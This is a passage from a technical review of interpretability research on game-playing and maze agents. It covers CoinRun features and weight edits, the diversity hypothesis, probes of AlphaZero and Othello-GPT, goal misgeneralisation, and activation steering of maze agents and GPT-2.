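Hilton and colleagues needed a way to label these directions. Feature visualisation usually starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase a chosen activation. This can produce recognisable textures and parts of objects with an ImageNet classifier, but with the CoinRun agent it produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer after the first. They tried shifting the image between steps, penalising extreme colours, changing the objective, and retraining the agent with noise or randomly generated artwork, but none of it helped. They suggest that the agent can recognise objects from small arrangements of pixels. These shortcuts work on the narrow range of images in the game but behave unpredictably when the optimisation searches among all possible images.

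They therefore used real frames, and for each direction they displayed the patches of gameplay that activated it most. These extreme examples don't show everything a feature responds to. For example, the coin feature also responded to the white square in the corner that means "moving right at full speed". They found this only when they looked for the strongest example at each position separately.

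Real examples are often more useful than synthetic ones for interpreting classifiers too. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit and asked them to predict which of two new images would activate it more. Real images helped more than synthetic ones. The problem with synthetic images is more severe in CoinRun, where they had almost no visible structure.

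### Diagnosing failures and editing weights

The trained agent fails about 1 level in 200. Hilton and colleagues stepped through some failures frame by frame with the attributions overlaid on the image. In one, a moving enemy briefly covers a buzzsaw. The agent has no memory, so nothing in the network represents the buzzsaw while it is hidden, and the agent drifts too far right in mid-air to avoid it when it reappears. In another, the agent presses "down" to delay a jump and steps off a box onto an enemy.

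They also looked for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the value estimate had predicted. At one point, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. At another point, it dropped from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent itself, grey-blue against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. These errors were too brief to change what the agent did.

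They picked the failures by hand, and the explanations are the kind that Atrey and colleagues warn about. The weight edits are stronger evidence because they make a prediction that could fail. If a direction $v$ is how the network detects buzzsaws, deleting it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. To delete it, Hilton and colleagues multiplied the weights of the next layer by

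$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which removes whatever part of the activations lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature deleted | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
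| "Enemy moving left" feature deleted | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit serves as a control for the other. Deleting the buzzsaw feature raised failures from buzzsaws about 34-fold but barely changed failures from enemies, and the enemy edit had no effect on failures from buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues report no measurable side effects, although the enemy edit also raised collisions with enemies moving right from 0.12% to 0.97%. This may be because an agent that fails to avoid an enemy moving left can hit it after it turns round.

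The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. The last row of the table shows that the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of buzzsaws when they were truly invisible, so the edit had less than half the effect of full blindness. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% before other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface did not reveal.

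The edits also provide little evidence about the agent's goals. Coins usually had positive attribution, yet this agent, like the one Langosco and colleagues tested, heads for the end of the level rather than the coin. A feature can raise the value estimate during training because it reliably accompanies success, even if the agent doesn't pursue it.

### The diversity hypothesis

Almost all the features that Hilton and colleagues could interpret were in the third of five convolutional layers, and they corresponded to objects. The earlier layers seemed mostly to contain memorised arrangements of colours, and the later ones contained mixtures of objects that were hard to make sense of. CoinRun randomises how objects are arranged in its levels, but not the small visual patterns, of which there are only a handful, or the rules of movement. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity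 hypothesis, which holds that a network will usually develop interpretable features for one level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training data varies enough at that level.

The "only if" half rests on the idea that a feature must be fairly general before a person can recognise it. A network that repeatedly sees the same few situations can memorise them, so training does not push it to develop general features. Hilton and colleagues propose that the "if" half holds very often in practice, but they do not expect it to hold strictly, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

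To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 fixed levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers, who were not told how many levels each agent had trained on, rated eight features of each agent on whether the feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table gives averages over the two agents and, for the ratings, over both researchers.

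| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

The overall trend is large, but the ratings are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess that an agent had seen few levels, because its value estimate rose smoothly, as if it had memorised the time left until the end. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues consider the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

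The criteria are also somewhat circular. A feature was rated lower if it connected background objects with the value estimate. But an agent that has memorised 100 levels might well use a particular piece of scenery as a sign that the coin is ten seconds away. A person could understand that feature perfectly, and it would still count as uninterpretable. The ratings therefore partly measure overfitting, which more levels would reduce anyway.

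### Evidence from other networks

Other studies of agents support the first step of the argument, that varied levels discourage memorisation. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), trained agents on levels in a fixed order. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but tests on random levels showed that they had learned almost nothing general. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) reports that performance on unseen levels improved in every environment as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 10,000. But better generalisation does not by itself make features interpretable. In the CoinRun experiment, going from 100 to 1,000 levels improved performance on unseen levels by 11 percentage points but did not improve the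 ratings.

The clearest evidence for the second step comes from a network that is not an agent. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model of superposition described earlier on datasets of different sizes. The network had two neurons for 10,000 features. When trained on plenty of data, it represented five features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. When trained on little data, it stored individual training examples instead of general features. The examples were evenly spaced around a circle, while the features had no clear arrangement.

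Adam Jermyn, who replicated the result, found that general features appeared once the dataset was large enough to contain each feature about ten times. The pattern was less clear in networks with more neurons. When he repeated one example many times in a large dataset, the network stored it alongside the general features. Hilton and colleagues had asked whether the hard-to-interpret features that networks learn from narrow training data would persist when the data is diverse, and some did in this toy model.

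In the toy model, more data does produce general features, which supports the hypothesis. But the network trained on little data was also easy to understand once Henighan and colleagues looked at examples instead of features. If something similar is true of the CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels, its features may have seemed uninterpretable because the raters were looking for objects, when the network had stored particular moments in particular levels. According to a later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team could not determine what the toy model was doing in the middle range, at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

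Atari games, which are closer to Cobbe and colleagues' fixed levels than to CoinRun, provide possible counterexamples to the hypothesis. Researchers at Uber, who published a collection of trained agents called the Atari Zoo, describe a Seaquest agent with neurons that detect the player's submarine, an interpretable feature even though the game has no randomly generated levels. The hypothesis may still hold, because the submarine appears all over the screen, which could make the training data diverse in the respect that matters. But without a measure of diversity chosen in advance, almost any interpretable feature could be explained this way. Hilton and colleagues list such a measure among their open questions.

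Their own attempt to add diversity at a lower level of abstraction also went against the "if" half, the claim that diversity is enough to produce interpretable features. Randomly generated artwork gave the agent far more varied images, but feature visualisation still produced clouds of colour. They suggest that diversity may matter only when the task requires the network to deal with it, and an agent can avoid a buzzsaw without identifying much about how it is drawn.

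Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine vision models, including pairs of similar design trained on about 1 million ImageNet pictures or 400 million pictures from the web. With natural examples, people predicted a unit's response correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models, and the larger datasets brought no improvement. This counts against the hope that networks will keep getting easier to interpret as their training becomes more varied, which Hilton and colleagues express for agents. It doesn't contradict the diversity hypothesis, which requires only *enough* diversity, because ImageNet may already have enough. The CoinRun ratings also levelled off after 30,000 levels. However, the models trained on web pictures also had a different training objective, and the test covered single units, whereas a feature may be a direction spread across many of them.

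## Linear probes for what game-playing networks represent

Hilton and colleagues first found features in the CoinRun network and then had to work out what each one responded to. With a linear probe, the researcher first picks a property, such as whether the player is in check, and then tests whether a linear function of the network's activations can predict it. Chess suits this approach because players have spent centuries naming the properties of a position that matter, and programmers have written code to compute many of them.

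### How a probe works

Let $z$ be the activations of one layer and $c$ the property. If the property is a number, the probe predicts

$$g(z) = w^{\top} z + b$$

and if it is a yes-or-no question, the probe passes the same sum through $\sigma$ to get a probability. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on inputs for which they know $c$, leave the network itself unchanged, and measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

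Suppose a layer has two neurons and $c$ is the number of pawns by which the player is ahead. In three positions the activations are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0), and the leads are 3, 0 and 2. The weights $w = (2, -1)$ with $b = 0$ fit all three exactly. In three new positions the true leads are 1, 3 and −1, and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 0. The usual score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - g(z))^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

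where $\bar{c}$ is the average lead. Here it is $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

The exact fit on the first three positions provides no evidence, because three adjustable numbers could have fitted any three leads. Real probes have many more adjustable numbers, so they can fit many more positions in the same way.

### Controls

Testing on new inputs catches much of this overfitting, but not all of it. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe for parts of speech could learn that "walk" is a verb. It would then do well on new sentences containing "walk" without using any grammatical information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever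 it appears, and train a second probe on these tags. The original probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the second probe's accuracy. Barez and colleagues explain that if selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether the probe relied on the property or on something irrelevant. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part-of-speech tagging were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to keep probes simple.

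Control tasks may make a probing method look less selective than it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective method compared. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the information a random task requires. A word's activations usually identify the word, which is enough to look up its random tag.

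For numerical properties, researchers can shuffle the values instead. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times and reports how much of the control's error the real probe removes. Other controls target a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations, copied from a language model's written reasoning, would let the model recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels only among activations from the same position controlled for this shortcut, and all 50 main probes still outperformed their controls.

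A probe for a chess endgame concept may only be detecting that many moves have passed, because late in a game there are fewer pieces and the kings are more active. AlphaZero also receives the move count directly as part of its input.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in a network trained without human games. They took many of the concepts from the code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores material, mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They drew the test positions from a fixed set of 100,000 human games, so the test stayed the same as the network changed during training. They studied the network without the tree search that AlphaZero uses in play.

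For each concept, they fitted a separate probe at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points in a million-step training run. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so they added a penalty that pushes most of a probe's weights to zero. The resulting scores show which layers a concept can be read from and when in training it becomes readable.

The grid includes two baselines, the input at layer zero and an untrained network at step zero. The untrained network is needed because even random weights spread the board over many more numbers, which can make a property easier to read. Both baselines were low for most concepts. A third baseline, probes for random labels, scored zero everywhere.

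Scores for many concepts stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly deeper in the network and levelled off at around layer 10. Not every concept followed this pattern, as these examples from the longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), show.

| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | $r^2$ above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 steps onwards |
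| Opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Score rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Peaks in an early layer of the trained network, then falls |
| Number of pawns on the bishop's colour | Low even at its best |
| Number of pieces each side has | Readable from the input and every layer, even before training |

The rise is gradual because each convolution combines only neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to follow a bishop's diagonal across the board. McGrath and colleagues also factorised the activations, as Hilton and colleagues had done for CoinRun, and found a first-layer factor that covered diagonal moves of three squares or fewer.

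Low scores are harder to interpret. When the score for threats falls in later layers, the network may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Pawn concepts may score badly because there are many pawns on the board, and a probe that used information about all of them would incur a larger penalty on its weights.

In all 12 extreme cases where the probe for Stockfish's total score favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search sometimes stops halfway through an exchange of pieces, so the network has to anticipate the next capture, whereas Stockfish searches further in such positions. This is plausible, and the threat of checkmate, which probes can also read from the network, concerns the next move. But the network is looking ahead only if this information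 affects its present move, and these probes do not test that. Later work on Leela Chess Zero combined a probe for future moves with edits to the activations.

### From readable to used

McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from the concept scores. When they used only the difference in piece counts, the fitted worth of each piece took about 128,000 training steps to approach the values that beginners learn. With broader concepts, material mattered early, while king safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. Many of these concepts became readable at about the same time.

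The timing suggests a connection, but the concept scores came from Stockfish's code, not AlphaZero's activations, and the network could compute similar values differently. Testing this by changing the position is difficult because chess concepts are entangled. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king and is open to capture. Moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check, so two concepts change at once. Editing the activations avoids this problem but may create activations that no real position would produce.

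Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material, that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety, and that the version at 128,000 steps was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. This is one expert's opinion, but it broadly matches the order in which the concepts gained weight, which gives that finding some independent support.

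### AlphaZero and the history of human play

Did AlphaZero learn chess in the order in which people did? McGrath and colleagues compared the variety of opening moves, measured by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of first move $i$. White has 20 possible first moves. An untrained network gives them all about the same probability, so $H = \log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits. After a million steps, the average over several training runs was 2.86 bits. Human play went the other way, from 0.33 bits in recorded games between 1400 and 1800, when almost everyone moved the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century.

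Part of this contrast comes from how the comparison was set up. AlphaZero's early moves vary because its weights start out random, and its training adds noise to keep the games diverse. According to the preprint, the early human figure is based on only 135 games. McGrath and colleagues also note that the human record mostly covers fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's includes its games as a beginner.

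Separate training runs can produce networks that develop much the same concepts but prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of at least 86%, and the other two gave the other reply at least 89%. The readable concepts were more stable across runs, with a second run producing similar grids.

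### Teaching grandmasters new concepts

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts they tested for, and most of the factors they found in later layers remained unexplained. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that human players lacked, using the preferences of AlphaZero's tree search instead of human labels.

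In a given position, the search prefers one line of play to another. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept explains the preference and that a direction $v$ in the activations represents it. They look for a sparse $v$ that satisfies

$$v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and the rejected line. For a concept that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength chose different moves, since these were likely to involve something the network learned late.

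The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* first tested the general approach on known concepts. It found vectors for themes from a set of chess puzzles and added each vector to AlphaZero's activations. The network then solved more puzzles on that theme, and the gain was larger for vectors that had done better on test data. This is evidence that such directions can influence moves, although the test used human themes and not the new concepts.

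Two filters removed most of the candidates:

- **Teachability.** For each concept, Schut and colleagues looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained this student on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The requirement for a suitable student eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
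- **Novelty.** They collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and as many in human games, and kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its vector better. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

About 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. But the novelty filter compares samples of games, so passing it does not show that no person has ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may combine familiar ones in an unfamiliar setting.

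In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn move by Black, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but giving up a queen for a long-term advantage is rare.

The four grandmasters who took part were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

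| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The larger error would make the gain much less certain.

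Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no comparison group that trained on random positions, so it is unclear whether they learned the specific concepts or learned that the answer to these puzzles was usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, but think grandmasters are less susceptible to it because they look for unobvious ideas anyway. They also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and they call the study a proof of concept. Teaching the same number of grandmasters from unrelated AlphaZero positions would help separate the two explanations.

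### A board learned without reward

AlphaZero receives the board as input, whereas Othello-GPT, a small transformer, has to reconstruct it. In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any enemy discs caught in a line between two of their own, so a square can change colour many times. Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained the network to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or the board. As Nanda and colleagues stress in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), its training data consisted of random legal moves. It was not rewarded for winning and had no good play to imitate.

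Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe to recover the board from the activations. Nanda and colleagues succeeded with a linear one after changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "the current player's" and "the opponent's". Some of the low scores in AlphaZero may likewise reflect a poor choice of concept rather than missing information. Both teams also edited the activations and found that the predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, so the network uses this representation.

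Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2. The models learned very similar board features, and each reached up to 99% accuracy when Yuan and Søgaard matched these features to the board without labelled examples. The result is therefore not specific to one network, although all seven are transformers trained to predict moves.

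### Maps learned through reward

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach a point at a given distance and direction. The agents could sense only their own movement, and their recurrent networks had no component designed for mapping. The agents still reached the goal about 95% of the time in new environments. They followed walls, took shortcuts and used about 1,000 steps of past experience.

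Wijmans and colleagues found maps of the surroundings in the agents' memories, and neurons that detected collisions. The maps were selective and depended on the task, as one would expect if training preserves only the information that helps the agent reach its goal. A general tendency to record everything would produce a fuller map.

### Is reward necessary?

Othello-GPT learned to represent the state of a game without any reward, while the blind agents show that reward can be enough, even without demonstrations or a map in the input. Both tasks are hard to do without the hidden information. A network can't reliably predict legal Othello moves without tracking the discs, and a blind agent can't take a shortcut without some record of where it has been. For representations of the current state, the task therefore seems to matter more than whether the training signal is a reward.

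The same may not be true of concepts about good play. Distinguishing a strong position from a weak one with the same legal moves does not help Othello-GPT with its training task, whereas AlphaZero is trained to predict who will win, so AlphaZero probably represents an advantage more clearly. But the two networks also differ in game, architecture, input and use of search, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reward.

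A cleaner experiment would add a third network to Nanda's proposed comparison between an agent and a network trained to copy it. The third network would have the same design but learn only to predict random legal moves in the same game. Probes for the board should succeed in all three. If probes for strategic concepts succeeded in the agent and its copy but not in the third network, learning to play well would be enough to produce those concepts, whether from reward or by imitation. If they succeeded only in the agent, reward would be the more likely cause.

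## Steering a maze agent, and steering language models

Probes can show what information an agent has, but not how it will use that information in a new situation. For example, the CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin, a case of goal misgeneralisation. Researchers studying a similar agent, trained on mazes, found that they could redirect it by editing its activations. Some of them then steered language models in much the same way.

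### When the coin moves

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on games in which the intended goal coincided with something simpler, then tested them where the two differed. The agents were convolutional networks without memory, trained with PPO on 100,000 generated levels.

| Game | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
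|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere the agent can reach | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | Reward for reaching the line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, reward only for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

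As with the coin and the end of the level, "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" earned the same reward during training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a larger version of this design. Its mazes have goal objects in three colours and four shapes, and some contain a second object that doesn't affect the reward.

In CoinRun, agents went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly when it continued to learn in levels with moved coins, without any information about the reward there. The cheese maze needed more variety.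 Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and the agent still relied on location until that region was quite large. Evan Hubinger proposed this maze, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version with a simpler layout.

An agent's value estimate can be a misleading guide to its goal, though it is an obvious place to look. In CoinRun, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The policy also didn't match the estimate. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, yet the agent carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value head had learned something like "be at the wall" and the policy head something like "move right", so anyone who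 had inferred the goal from the value head would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Is "goal" the right word for either? An agent that has merely memorised a route also ends up somewhere. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

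The first explanation is that the behaviour comes from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, and the second is that it comes from a "device" $d$ following a fixed rule. In the gridworld, a device reacts only to the type of cell it is facing. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward function or rule is beforehand. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the test and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. The probability of coming from an agent was 99.99% for a path straight to the goal's old position and 7% for one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

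Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with simple rules, so the exercise tests the definition, not a trained network. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The definition also concerns only behaviour, so it does not establish what the network represents.

### When the maze agent goes for the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares of a 25 × 25 grid. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights, and its input is a small image of the whole maze.

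They first studied the agent's behaviour. From 10,000 random mazes, they kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the familiar region and the path to it split off from the path to the corner at a "decision square". Although the agent was known for ignoring the cheese, it reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In some of the others, it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

A logistic regression on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was farther from the top right corner in a straight line, or farther from the decision square, measured either in steps or in a straight line.

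The last of these is odd, because only the number of steps should matter to an agent that takes the best route. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it, even if walls make the route long. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance to the decision square lowered accuracy only to 81.7%. When they ran the regression on 12 agents trained with other cheese regions, the coefficient for this distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in a fourth.

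### Eleven channels

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. By looking at the grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activity appeared at the position of the cheese and moved with it. They then used activation patching, replacing these channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should affect the agent's behavior only when the cheese is in a different position in the other maze.

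In 200 mazes, replacing the 11 channels changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the decision largely through the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

The results are less favourable on a broader measure. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes and compared this average with the one for 11 randomly chosen channels.

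| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The random channels were not sensitive to the cheese's location, as one would hope. But for the cheese channels, more than two thirds of the effect remained even when the cheese stayed in the same place. Mini and colleagues admit that this result is weaker than they expected. The average includes many squares where moving the cheese would not change the best move, which probably dilutes the effect of cheese location. That effect should be largest at decision squares.

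Next they tried to redirect the agent by hand. They removed the cheese and set a single activation in one channel, number 55, to +5.5 at a chosen position. The agent often went there. To measure how often, they computed a score for each target square,

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are the moves along the only direct path to the target. This is the typical probability of a correct move at each step. In 13 × 13 mazes it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

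This score is less impressive than it sounds, because at a probability of 0.695 per step, the agent would walk a ten-step path without a detour only 2.6% of the time, although it might still arrive by a less direct way. The edits raised the score for targets at all distances from the usual route to the top right corner, but squares far from this route remained hard to steer the agent to. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Still, editing one number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent somewhere new.

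### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues also steered the agent without choosing channels. Let $A(m, x_c, x_a)$ be the activations of the same layer in maze $m$, with the cheese at $x_c$ and the agent at $x_a$. They ran the network at the starting square $s$, once with the cheese and once without, and took the difference:

$$v = A(m, x_c, s) - A(m, \varnothing, s)$$

This is the "cheese vector". As the agent moved through the maze, they added a multiple of it at every step:

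$$A'(m, x_c, x_a) = A(m, x_c, x_a) + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = -1$, the probability of moving towards the cheese at decision squares fell substantially across 100 mazes. This has to happen at the starting square, because putting $x_a = s$ into the second equation cancels the terms with cheese and leaves $A(m, \varnothing, s)$, exactly what the later layers would receive if there were no cheese. The same vector also kept working after the agent had moved, which the equation does not guarantee. It worked in another maze too, if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In most of the mazes examined closely, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a few it did not.

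*Adding* the cheese vector had no effect. Mini and colleagues made a second vector, the "top-right vector", by opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector drew the agent further into the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects. Turner, who supervised the project, calls this mixing "limited but substantial" in a post about the top-right vector.

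### Another study of the maze agents

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used activation maps and saliency maps to re-examine Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. They found responses to walls, paths and corners in the first layer. In the next block, some channels responded near the mouse that represents the agent, but none responded only to the cheese. They suggested that the network might ignore the cheese because its position in training was so predictable, or that it might identify the cheese in deeper layers. The second explanation seems more likely, given the 11 channels that Mini and colleagues found.

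Their behavioural tests used a few hand-made mazes. When there was no cheese, the agent moved up with more than 80% probability. This could be a habit of moving up or an attraction to the corner, so they built a maze in which the path to the corner began with a step to the left. The agent took that step with 96% probability, which is evidence against a habit of moving up.

In another maze, with the cheese at the bottom left, the agent moved right with a probability of 69%. The corner may have been a subgoal that the agent had to reach before turning to the cheese, so Trim and Grayston tested this by starting the agent there. It moved down with a probability of about 51%, while the moves towards the cheese had a combined probability of less than 10%. This is evidence against the subgoal hypothesis, and a good example of following up a saliency map with an experiment. But each conclusion depends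 on one maze, and Mini and colleagues' statistics show how much the same agent's choices can vary with the layout.

### From mazes to language models

The maze results first appeared as a series of posts, *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023), under Turner's online name. By then the group had steered the maze agent, and it moved on to language models. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) shares three authors with the maze paper.

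They mention earlier work on image generators, in which researchers added a "smile" direction to make a face smile, and arithmetic on word vectors. They also cite Subramani and colleagues, who used gradient descent to extract steering vectors from a language model in 2022. The maze agent was an early test of the method for this group, but they do not claim that the idea came from mazes, and they cite the maze paper only for the observation that edits work best in the middle layers. Mini and colleagues in turn present their own work as evidence that such techniques can also steer a reinforcement learning policy.

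For a language model, the two inputs are prompts. Take "Love" and "Hate", pad them to the same length, record the activations $h_+$ and $h_-$ entering some layer, and add the scaled difference to the activations $h$ for the user's prompt:

$$h' = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

The user chooses the layer and the strength $c$. Given "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL normally continued with an insult, but with this vector it continued with a declaration of love. In one respect this is a harder test than the maze, because the vector comes from the words "Love" and "Hate" but has to affect a different sentence, whereas the agent used the cheese vector in the same maze it came from.

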